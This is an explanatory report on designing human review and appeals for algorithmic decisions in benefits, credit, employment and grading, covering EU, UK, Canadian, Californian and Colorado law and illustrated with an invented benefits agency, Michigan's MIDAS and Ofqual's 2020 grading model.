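# Human review of algorithmic decisions: designing appeals with a real human decision-maker

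## What human review of an algorithmic decision is

Human review of an algorithmic decision means that a person with the power to change the result considers a case in which a computer system has scored, flagged or ranked somebody. Public bodies and companies use such systems when they decide on benefits, licences, loans, jobs and medical cover. The software can be as simple as a set of fixed rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers such systems as well as those that learn from data in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

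Human review of an algorithmic decision covers practices that have little in common. An official may approve a recommendation before a letter goes out, or a tribunal may hear the recipient's case months later, and an organisation can have either kind of review without the other.

### Outputs and decisions

An algorithmic output is the score, flag, ranking or recommendation that a system produces about a person. The decision is what an organisation then does with it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives an example in *What is ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. A car insurer's system reads drivers' social media posts, sorts the drivers into "safe" and "unsafe", and turns the result into a risk score. The score is only a profile of the driver. The automated decision happens when the insurer uses the score to set the premium without meaningful human involvement.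 The ICO warns that organisations that confuse the two may look for human involvement at the wrong point. For example, an analyst might check that the score was calculated correctly while nobody reviews the premium.

Some automatic refusals involve no judgement by the system. When a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, its software only applies that rule. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) contrasts this with a lettings platform that blocks a lease after weighing a person's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour. On review, the would-be tenant can argue that the system misjudged them, while a customer with the wrong card can only object to the rule.

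### Before the decision or after it

In this report, the case officer is the person who makes or confirms the first decision with the help of an algorithm's output. Human involvement is meaningful if the case officer considers the case before the decision takes effect and has the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome. Without meaningful involvement, the decision is solely automated, even if a human clicked a button along the way. Human intervention happens later, when a person reviews a solely automated decision because the individual affected has asked for it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) tells organisations not to confuse the two, because in UK law involvement helps determine whether the special rules on automated decisions apply, while intervention is one of the safeguards those rules require.

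Two of the ICO's examples show the difference between involvement and intervention. In the example of involvement, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. In the example of intervention, a bank's system sets credit limits in real time, and a human looks at a case only if the customer challenges it, so the original decision is solely automated. Spot checks count as neither, because they leave some decisions unexamined and are not a response to a customer's challenge.

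Policymakers have long treated both timings as legitimate. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, describes a European Commission white paper from that year which said that a human should always make the decision to refuse a social security application, but that a machine could refuse a credit card application with human review afterwards. Human involvement beforehand covers everyone, including people who would never complain, and can stop a mistake before it harms anyone. Intervention afterwards helps only those who ask for it, and they live with the decision while they wait. But they usually provide their own account of the facts, which the case officer never had.

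### Three common arrangements

In the most automated arrangement, the system decides and a human hears challenges. Finland's Legal Register Centre works roughly this way. According to its *Automated decision-making*, the agency automates only matters that need no case-by-case consideration or that a person has already considered, and it refers a matter to a person when the conditions for automation are not met. It tells people when a system has resolved their case, and they can apply for administrative review of a refusal. Finnish Customs has started to use automated decision-making for requests for administrative review too, so a rule that requires only "a review" does not guarantee that a person will carry it out.

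A route for objections can also exist but reach almost nobody. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, the system that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used to detect fraud. MIDAS flagged people and sent them automated questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody monitored. When people didn't reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these findings were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a human had reviewed. The gap suggests that the reviewers helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. After a class action, the state committed to involving a human in every fraud determination.

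That commitment moved Michigan towards a second arrangement, in which the system recommends and a case officer decides. At the Finnish patent and registration office (PRH), software drafts the decision in some matters, and an officer verifies and finalises the draft and makes the decision. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the rating.

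Frequent agreement can be appropriate, since a good tool is usually right. It becomes a concern when it reflects automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. By the time the officer sees a recommendation, the system has already selected which data count and drawn inferences from them. The EDPS therefore wants organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the process is automated and to build in oversight accordingly. In the extreme case, the human is a rubber stamp who formally approves outputs without considering whether they are right. Such a reviewer can be hard to tell apart from one who has thought about each case and agreed.

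Tax authorities and fraud units often use a system only to list whom to investigate. A human then gathers the evidence and reaches a finding, which the person investigated can challenge. The selection itself is harder to challenge. Somebody cleared after an intrusive inquiry has no adverse decision to appeal, and if the system unfairly singles out one group, each individual finding may still be correct. Whether selection amounts to a decision depends on what follows from it. The ICO treats a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency as making automated decisions when no human is meaningfully involved, presumably because a patient's place in the queue matters a great deal.

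### A benefits agency as a worked example

The calculations from here on use an invented agency that pays a benefit. Its system scores 100,000 claims a year and recommends suspending payment on 10,000 of them. Case officers look at each recommendation and either confirm it or override it by letting the payment continue. A later audit finds that 2,000 of the 10,000 recommendations were wrong.

So one recommendation in five is wrong. Officers who confirmed every recommendation unread would still be right four times out of five, but 2,000 people would lose money they should have kept. Officers who made no mistakes would override 2,000 recommendations and confirm 8,000. Real officers could confirm some bad recommendations and override some good ones. They don't have the audit when they decide, so a wrong recommendation may look much like a right one.

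A claimant whose payment stops can challenge the suspension. The person who then reconsiders the case is the reviewer. A reviewer overturns a disputed decision by changing it after it has taken effect, whereas an officer overrides a recommendation before it takes effect, usually on the basis of the file alone.

The audit covers only the 10,000 claims. The agency may have wrongly kept paying some of the other 90,000, but appeals won't reveal those errors because claimants challenge only decisions that hurt them.

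If the agency had let the system suspend payments by itself, all 2,000 people would have lost their money first, and a human would have seen only the cases of those who objected. The agency could also have used the scores to choose which claims to investigate. The 2,000 people would then have faced an inquiry but kept their payments in the meantime, unless the agency suspended payments before investigating.

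### Internal review and external appeal

A challenge can go to the organisation that made the decision or to somebody outside it. Mullen (2021), in *Internal Review Systems and Administrative Justice*, defines internal review as a process in which an administrative organisation reconsiders its own decisions, and distinguishes it from tribunals, courts and ombudsmen. Australia's disability insurance agency offers both in sequence. According to the NDIS's *Reviewing our decisions*, a staff member who had no part in the original decision reviews it, and a person who still disagrees can go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The second step is an external appeal, which here means any reconsideration by an outside body.

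Independence distinguishes appeal from internal review more reliably than thoroughness does. One older account that Mullen discusses relied partly on thoroughness, with review confined to limited grounds and appeal open to any. But many internal reviewers can consider the merits, and some can make a fresh decision, which means deciding the case anew instead of only checking the first decision for error. Internal procedures also vary in whether the reviewer accepts new evidence and whether the claimant can speak to the reviewer or only submit a request.

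Internal review should be quicker, cheaper and less daunting than a tribunal, and an organisation that finds its own mistakes is well placed to stop making them. This second benefit should be particularly important where a single system issues thousands of recommendations. But a weak internal review delays access to the tribunal and may wear people out before they get there, so the order of the steps matters. Since 2013, most people in Britain who dispute a benefit decision have had to ask the department to reconsider it before they could appeal. In the late 1960s, by contrast, an appeal over one British benefit automatically triggered an internal check. In one sample, 23.2% of cases ended that way, without a hearing and without the claimant having to ask twice.

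Mullen concludes from systems in the UK, Australia and Canada that internal review has not delivered the benefits its supporters claim, but cautions that there is little research. New Zealand's official guidance on drafting laws is more favourable to internal review as a way to correct mistakes, but the Legislation Advisory Committee's *Creating a system of appeal, review, and complaint* says drafters must still consider whether people should have a right of appeal.

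### What review is supposed to achieve

Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine reasons a rule might add a human to an automated process, and complain that policymakers rarely state which one they have in mind. Some, such as preserving jobs or slowing a system down, have little to do with the person affected. Five aims matter most for someone designing an appeal.

The obvious purpose of human review is to correct errors. A closely related purpose is to take in facts that the system lacks. Crootof, Kaminski and Price give the case of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is sensible for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. The software has not malfunctioned, but it lacks this fact about the patient. In a benefits office, the missing fact might be a hardship that the claimant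 never documented, which a reviewer can't discover by reading the file.

A human can also exercise discretion, which means departing from the usual result when it would be unreasonable. Koulu regards discretion as central to what is legally expected of a human decision-maker, but also as a constant risk of arbitrary decisions. An agency that tailors every decision to the individual case loses some of the consistency it bought the system to achieve.

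Koulu cites research on procedural justice that found people feel heard when they can speak their mind, even without written reasons. Koulu does not insist on a hearing in every case, and points out that courts and agencies already decide routine matters with no real encounter.

Finally, review can make someone answerable for the decision. This is fair if the reviewer had the power, information and time to decide. If not, the reviewer takes the blame for a system that other people designed, bought and switched on. The researcher M.C. Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

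These aims call for different designs. Crootof, Kaminski and Price observe that a human who corrects errors must be able to change the result, whereas one who explains the result needs insight into how the system reached it but not the power to change it. In the benefits agency, a trained officer with good access to records might catch a payslip matched to the wrong claimant in a few minutes, without speaking to anybody. Giving claimants a hearing takes a phone call or a meeting, so the agency can handle far fewer cases per day. If that officer is the only human involved, the agency can correct errors but hardly gives claimants a hearing. Claimants who can speak only to a sympathetic listener with no power to restore a payment will probably notice that the conversation does little to correct errors.

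The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) states that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not be in production until its operator has dealt with the risks. The EDPS gives no figure for "frequent", but if one suspension in five is wrong, that would probably count.

### The regulator as rule-maker and as user

One way a regulator deals with human review is by writing rules on what other organisations' safeguards must look like. *The benefits and harms of algorithms* (DRCF, 2022), a paper by four British regulators, lists the tools available to them, from guidance and codes of practice to enforcement and fines. The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is one example. The March 2026 version was still a draft, and according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will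 inform a statutory code. Because a regulator will never see most of the cases its rules govern, it has to specify in advance what the human is there to do and what records would show that they did it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price suggest that a regulator unwilling to prescribe the human's role can at least make organisations declare it.

Regulators also use algorithms to make their own decisions. In 2020 Ofqual, which regulates examinations in England, used one to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Teachers' predictions can be generous, so this is not an error rate. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied, and the EDPS cites the episode as an example of symbolic oversight. Like the benefits agency, a regulator that uses an algorithm this way must find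 the staff, give them the time and authority to disagree with the system, and answer the people who challenge the result.

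## When the law requires a human decision or review

General laws on automated decisions use two tests for when a person is entitled to a human decision or review. The older test applies only if the decision was solely automated. The newer one applies if the algorithm's output influenced the decision, even if a human made it. At the benefits agency, case officers look at all 10,000 recommendations to suspend payment. If their involvement is meaningful, the older test gives none of the claimants a right to have a human look again, while the newer test can cover every claimant whose payment stops.

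Neither test replaces appeal rights that exist for other reasons. A benefit claimant can usually appeal under social security law whether or not the agency used software. A person turned down by a landlord or card issuer often has no such right, so the wording of a general law may determine whether anyone reconsiders their case.

### When the decision is solely automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to public bodies and companies across the EU since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it binds an organisation even if nobody objects. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU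 or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

Public bodies will usually have to rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. For these decisions, Article 22 requires only that the authorising law contain suitable safeguards, so a benefits claimant's right to human review may depend on the wording of a national statute. Decisions based on health data or other sensitive data also need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Policing falls under a separate directive.

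The UK started from the same text but has dropped the general prohibition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now leave most kinds of significant decision to software if they provide four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result.

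Two restrictions remain, according to the ICO. An organisation can't automate these decisions if its legal ground for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a set of pre-approved public-interest purposes. It also can't base them on sensitive data without the person's explicit consent, unless a substantial public interest condition applies and the decision is necessary for a contract or is required or authorised by law. An agency that pays a disability benefit would have to satisfy the rule on sensitive data, because its files contain medical evidence.

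The UK safeguards, like Article 22, apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The ICO counts the refusal of a benefit or a licence as a legal effect, and gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a similarly significant one. The same decision can hurt some people much more than others, and the ICO says an organisation that can't reliably identify those people should give everyone the safeguards. The ICO issued this guidance as a draft on 31 March 2026, so organisations should check for a final version before they settle their procedures, though the statutory duties apply whether or not the guidance is final.

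The EU may loosen Article 22 as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, one half of which would amend the GDPR and the other half the AI Act. The GDPR half would let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* records that the file went to two committees and that an EU advisory body gave its opinion on 18 March 2026. By June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the two halves had "diverged sharply", with a provisional agreement on the AI half. Article 22 therefore still applied in its original form at that point. Anyone drafting procedures around it should track the proposal (file number 2025/0360).

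From 1 January 2027, California will apply a version of the same test in regulations under its consumer privacy act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the regulations cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

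The California regulations apply to businesses with annual revenue above roughly $28 million, and to smaller ones that either handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. They cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or health care, but not public benefits or insurance. A covered business must either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. This requirement doesn't apply to tools that only assess an applicant's ability to perform in a job or on a course, as long as they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate.

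### The incentive to add a nominal human

When legal safeguards apply only to "solely automated" decisions, organisations have a reason to employ a person who changes nothing. Suppose the benefits agency let its system suspend 10,000 people's payments by itself. Under the UK rules, it would owe those people the safeguards. If it instead told its officers to click "confirm" on every recommendation without reading it, the same payments would be suspended, but the agency could say that a human had made each decision. If the law accepted this, the claimants would lose their right to challenge the result under data protection law.

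The researcher Ben Wagner called this arrangement "quasi-automation" in 2019. He warned that rules written for purely automated decisions would not apply once a human was rubber-stamping those decisions, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). An organisation may add a human reviewer in good faith, conclude that Article 22 no longer applies, and then let workloads grow until the reviewer has no time to read the cases.

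The Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and erase allegedly incorrect data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but would not reveal the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

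The Court of Justice held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise there would be a gap in applicants' protection, because the lender could point to its own staff and would not know how SCHUFA had produced the score, while SCHUFA would know but would have made no decision. Under the ruling, the mere presence of an employee at the bank does not take the score outside Article 22. A later ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, concerns how much the producer of a score must explain.

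The meaning of "strongly" is open to dispute, because the court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to draw strongly on it, or how much else the lender must consider to avoid doing so. A human at the credit agency can correct a score but can't grant the loan, so an applicant who wins a review there may have to apply to the lender again. The ruling also concerned two separate organisations, one producing the score and the other acting on it. The benefits agency does both, so there is less of a gap in legal protection to close. The more natural argument would be that an officer's click does not stop the decision from being solely automated.

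UK courts are not bound by SCHUFA, which was decided after the UK had left the EU's legal system. Parliament has defined a solely automated decision in statute as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts. The ICO says that designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement, and its criteria for the person who looks at the case would clearly exclude an officer who confirms recommendations without reading them.

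But the UK wording doesn't treat producing a score as the decision, as SCHUFA does, and the ICO treats a score by itself as only a profile. If a loan officer in London properly considers a score bought from a credit agency and refuses the loan, the decision falls outside Articles 22A to 22D, even if the score was wrong and made the difference. In Frankfurt, the credit agency could still have to give the applicant the protection of Article 22.

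Even with better wording, the organisation would probably still hold the evidence of what its officer did, while the claimant would see only a letter. An organisation that wrongly classes its decisions as human will not tell people that they have a right to intervention, so few will ask for it. An officer can also consider a case carefully and still be wrong. If the benefits agency's officers gave every file real attention, any of the 2,000 bad recommendations they still confirmed would become human decisions, with no right to intervention under either law. Both laws in effect treat careful human involvement before a decision as a substitute for review afterwards, even though the officer may never have heard the claimant's side.

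### When the output influenced the decision

Other laws apply whether or not a human took part in the decision. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including decisions on public benefits, creditworthiness, recruitment and school admissions. The creditworthiness entry excludes tools for detecting financial fraud. A listed system that doesn't profile people isn't considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome. Letting the benefits agency's officers make the final decision would not take its system off the list.

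Article 14 binds the provider, usually the company that built the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias and being able to disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell those affected that it is using a high-risk system. These articles require that someone be able to intervene, but generally not that someone consider each case. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

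Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That explanation may help them win a challenge, but the Act doesn't create a right of appeal, so they would have to bring the challenge under another law.

The EU has postponed the main duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert reports that the Council adopted the amending regulation on 29 June 2026. iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The deal also set fixed dates for the duty to inform people under Article 26. The original start date may still hold for Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But Article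 86 covers only high-risk systems, so a claimant would have trouble using it before the rules on what is high-risk apply. Public authorities may have longer, because the 2024 Act gave systems they already used until August 2030 to comply.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a government policy rather than a statute. It binds most federal departments, but not provinces or companies, and excludes national security systems. It covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker, and departments have had to comply since April 2020. Before using a system, a department must complete an impact assessment that assigns it one of four impact levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two. At every level, the department must tell people what recourse they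 have, though the directive relies on existing appeal routes.

The levels depend partly on how long the effects last and how easy they are to reverse. A Canadian benefits agency could avoid the requirement for a human decision by arguing that suspending a payment has only moderate, temporary effects, since it can restore the payment later. But the effects may be serious and lasting for a claimant who misses the rent in the meantime.

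Governor Newsom signed California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with supporting information before anyone acts on it. Law firms' summaries mention personnel records, work product and witness interviews as possible support. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

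Unusually, SB 947 specifies what the human must do with the output, and just clicking to approve it would not be enough. But an employer that treats the output as one factor among several can argue that it did not rely "primarily" on the output, much like the argument over "strongly" in SCHUFA. The required review also happens entirely before the decision. Afterwards, the worker receives a notice that the employer relied primarily on a system and can ask for a description of the data, but this falls short of an appeal. Only public authorities can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

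### Colorado's replacement act

Colorado has the broadest right to human review of these laws, but press reports have given the wrong start date for it. The governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the legislature's page *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It replaced a 2024 act, SB 24-205, which never took effect. On 8 June 2026, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) announced a right to appeal against AI decisions, but 30 June was the start date of the 2024 act. Boudjalis, in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, had described the two competing dates while the replacement was still a proposal.

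That page also lists 14 May as the effective date, which could wrongly suggest that the whole act applied from then. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), only a few provisions, mostly on rulemaking, took effect when the bill was signed. The rest applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* confirms that the October 2026 rulemaking concerns this new act.

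The act applies if an output "materially influences" a decision on education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The act applies to organisations of any size, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that nonprofits are included. It covers decisions on public benefits, but it places its duties on a "person doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear from its definitions whether that includes a state agency.

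After an adverse decision, the person affected can ask for meaningful human review. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to it. The person keeps this right even if a case officer was involved earlier, so the rule addresses human involvement that is only nominal more directly than SCHUFA or the UK statute does.

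The exceptions narrow these rights considerably. The organisation has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Health-care bodies covered by federal health privacy law are largely exempt except as employers, and insurers subject to Colorado's law on insurance algorithms count as compliant. The act does not treat activities relating to fraud-prevention technology as consequential decisions, so a fraud-detection system like Michigan's MIDAS might fall outside it. Only the attorney general can enforce the rights, and until 2030 must usually give the organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

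Many practical details depend on rules that were still in draft when the comment period closed on 26 October 2026. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August. It called for a reviewer who had not made the original decision, whenever feasible, and barred automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. The draft presumed review to be commercially reasonable if a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as housing. In every case, an organisation that claimed review was not commercially reasonable had to prove it.

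Two examples in the August draft show how much review could vary. In one, a property company refuses to renew a lease because its system counted rental violations of which the tenant had been cleared. The reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence, because the software lacks that fact and rerunning it would not help. In the other, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer may stop after checking that the software worked and that the credit score was below the cut-off. The human role would then be nominal at the appeal stage too, which is hard to reconcile with the act's requirement that the reviewer consider primary evidence and not default to the output.

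Under a revised draft of 6 October, an output is presumed to have influenced a decision if it was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the tool would trigger the presumption, so organisations would have less reason to use human reviewers.

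The point about correlation is right. In the benefits agency, officers who made no mistakes would still agree with 8,000 of the 10,000 recommendations, and the presumption would cover all 8,000. But this only means that those claimants receive a notice and can ask for a review. The agency can also rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. Without a presumption, somebody outside the agency would have to prove what an officer had been thinking. It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the organisation that keeps the records.

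Consumer groups think the drafts are too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation that testified at the October hearing, argued that many of the rules would let organisations keep avoiding responsibility. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment by Kerry Thornhill, who asked for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker considered. Such records would make it easier to rebut the presumption honestly and harder to rebut it with an account put together afterwards.

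### The laws compared

| Law | Who must comply | Trigger | What the human must do | Main exceptions or limits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Public bodies and companies | Solely automated, significant decision | Intervene on request, if automation rests on contract or consent | Authorising law sets its own safeguards; separate rules for policing | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | Public bodies and companies | No meaningful human involvement in a significant decision | Intervene on request | Tighter limits on sensitive data | 5 February 2026 |
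| California privacy regulations | Larger or data-heavy businesses | Significant decision without human involvement | Hear an appeal, unless the business offers an opt-out | Some admission and hiring tools | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act Articles 14, 26 and 86 | Providers and deployers | High-risk system | Oversee the system, with power to override; no right of review | Listed systems that pose no significant risk | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; Article 86 uncertain |
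| Canada's Directive | Most federal departments | System assists or replaces human judgement | Make the final decision on the upper two impact levels | National security systems | April 2020 |
| California SB 947 | Employers | Primary reliance on a system to discipline or dismiss | Corroborate the output before anyone acts on it | Decisions where the output is a lesser factor | 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Persons doing business in Colorado; state agencies unclear | Output materially influenced an adverse decision | Review on request, considering primary evidence | Commercial reasonableness; fraud prevention; much of health care and insurance | 1 January 2027 |

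## Deriving the appeal from the decision process

A claimant can have a legal right to human review even if nobody has decided which mistakes the reviewer must be able to correct. To decide this, an organisation can list the stages a case passes through, work out what could go wrong at each one, and give the reviewer enough evidence and authority to correct those errors. Copying the grounds of appeal from an older procedure is quicker, but whoever wrote that procedure probably had human mistakes in mind.

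### Mapping the stages

At the benefits agency, a claim goes through six stages before a payment stops. The agency collects data on the claimant's earnings and household. Software then matches this data to records from employers and the tax authority. A model scores the matched record, and the system recommends suspension if the score is above a threshold. A case officer confirms or overrides the recommendation. Finally, the agency sends the claimant a notice.

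For each stage, the designer asks what error could occur, who could notice it, which records that person would need, and who has the power to correct it. It helps to take the questions in that order, because the designer can't decide which records to keep or disclose without knowing who will look for the error. Even with all the records, that person may lack the power to correct it.

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists errors that are a useful starting point. The data used to train a model may be inaccurate, biased or irrelevant. The software may implement the law incorrectly. The data about one person may be wrong, incomplete, or correct but irrelevant. An official may misread an unclear recommendation. And a tool that works with probabilities will get some cases wrong even when everyone does their job properly.

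For the benefits agency, the map might look like this:

| Stage | Possible error | Who could detect it | Records they need | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | An employer reports the wrong earnings, or the form has no space for a relevant cost | The claimant | Each figure, with its source and date | The employer, for the original record; the agency, for its own copy |
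| Record matching | The software attaches the payslip of somebody with the same name | The claimant, or an officer who opens the record | The attached record and the details that produced the match | The agency's data team; a reviewer, if allowed to undo a match |
| Model | The score treats frequent changes of address as a sign of fraud | An analyst or auditor who compares many cases | The model version, its inputs, and later findings on whether it was right | The official responsible for the system, with the supplier |
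| Threshold | The cut-off is so low that ordinary overtime triggers a suspension | An analyst or auditor | Scores, the cut-off on the day, and error rates at different scores | A senior official |
| Case officer | The officer treats the recommendation as a finding, or overlooks a letter on file | The reviewer | What the officer opened, and the officer's reasons | The reviewer |
| Notice | The letter goes to an old address or gives the wrong reason | The claimant, if it arrives; otherwise staff who handle returned post | The letter as sent, with its date and address | The agency, by sending a new letter and restarting the time limit |

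Claimants are well placed to spot errors in the first two rows. They can recognise a stranger's payslip in seconds, but they can't tell from one letter that the threshold is too low, because that shows up only across hundreds of cases. The agency therefore needs audits as well as appeals, and a way for someone with many clients, such as a welfare adviser, to challenge the system as a whole. The last column matters because a reviewer can restore one person's payment but probably can't change the threshold, so the agency has to decide in advance who will receive the reviewer's findings and act on them.

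Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes five ways a challenge can fail. People may not know why they were refused. They may know the reason but have no evidence to test it, or have evidence but nowhere to take it. The body that hears them may have no standard for deciding who wins. Or they may win and find that nothing changes. Most laws and research on explaining algorithms deal only with the first problem. A claimant who is told that her income was too high still can't show that the agency used somebody else's payslip unless she can see it.

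Stewart also coded 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had ended, challengers who never obtained evidence about the system won 1 of 11, while those with at least partial access won 101 of 109. Stewart says this gap is almost certainly due to selection, and one researcher did all the coding. The measure of access is also flawed, because in borderline cases Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to manage anyway. Good records don't help if nobody has a duty to correct the error. In the six cases against online platforms, the challengers had full access to evidence about the algorithm and lost every time, because US law shields platforms from liability.

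### What an appeal limited to one stage misses

Suppose the matching software attaches a payslip to the file of a claimant who has the same name as the real earner, so her earnings seem to have doubled. Her score crosses the threshold, the officer sees high earnings and confirms the suspension, and the letter says that her income is too high.

If she can appeal only on the ground that the agency broke its own procedure, she will lose, because the officer followed every step. If the reviewer reruns the model, the same inputs will produce the same score. A right to correct inaccurate data might not help either, because the figures she gave and the employer's report about the other person were both accurate. The mistake is in the link between them, and a form for correcting figures may have no place to report that. She needs a reviewer who opens the matched record and has the power to detach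 it.

That reviewer could not help a claimant whose records are all correct but whose overtime put him over a badly chosen threshold, because there would be nothing to detach.

If people can appeal on the ground that the decision is wrong, whatever the cause, the agency doesn't have to predict every error. The reviewer decides afresh whether the claimant is entitled to the payment. This also covers cases in which a probabilistic tool produced a wrong result without any procedural mistake. The claimant doesn't have to work out which stage failed, which is fair, since the agency has the records. Somebody should still work it out, because if the reviewer restores the payment but leaves the namesake's payslip attached, the system may recommend suspension again the following month.

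### England's school grades in 2020

When the UK government cancelled school exams in March 2020, Ofqual had to find another way to award grades in England. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved in each subject, and ranked the students. Ofqual had good reason not to use the teachers' grades unadjusted, because they would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams English students take at 18, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%.

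Ofqual set out its method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). The model first worked out what proportion of a school's students should receive each grade in a subject, and then allocated the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. The proportion of students who should reach a given grade or higher was:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the proportion of the school's students who reached that grade in recent years. The model used national patterns to predict this year's grades from students' earlier exam results (q), and did the same for the school's previous students (p). If this year's students had stronger earlier results, q was higher than p and the school received more high grades. Some students had no earlier results, so the model multiplied the adjustment, q − p, by r, the proportion of students who had them. This proportion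 was calculated separately for past and current students, and the model used the lower figure.

In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's past students had achieved a B or better. The two predictions were 43.7% for the current students and 38.3% for the earlier ones, and r was 0.89. The school's new proportion was therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or about 47.5%. It had 35 students, so the top 17 in the ranking provisionally received at least a B and the eighteenth received a C, even if the teacher had submitted a B. The model then converted these positions into notional marks and set national cut-offs, which could still change the grade of a student close to a boundary. Senior examiners normally look at students' work before they settle the boundaries, but they had none to look at in 2020.

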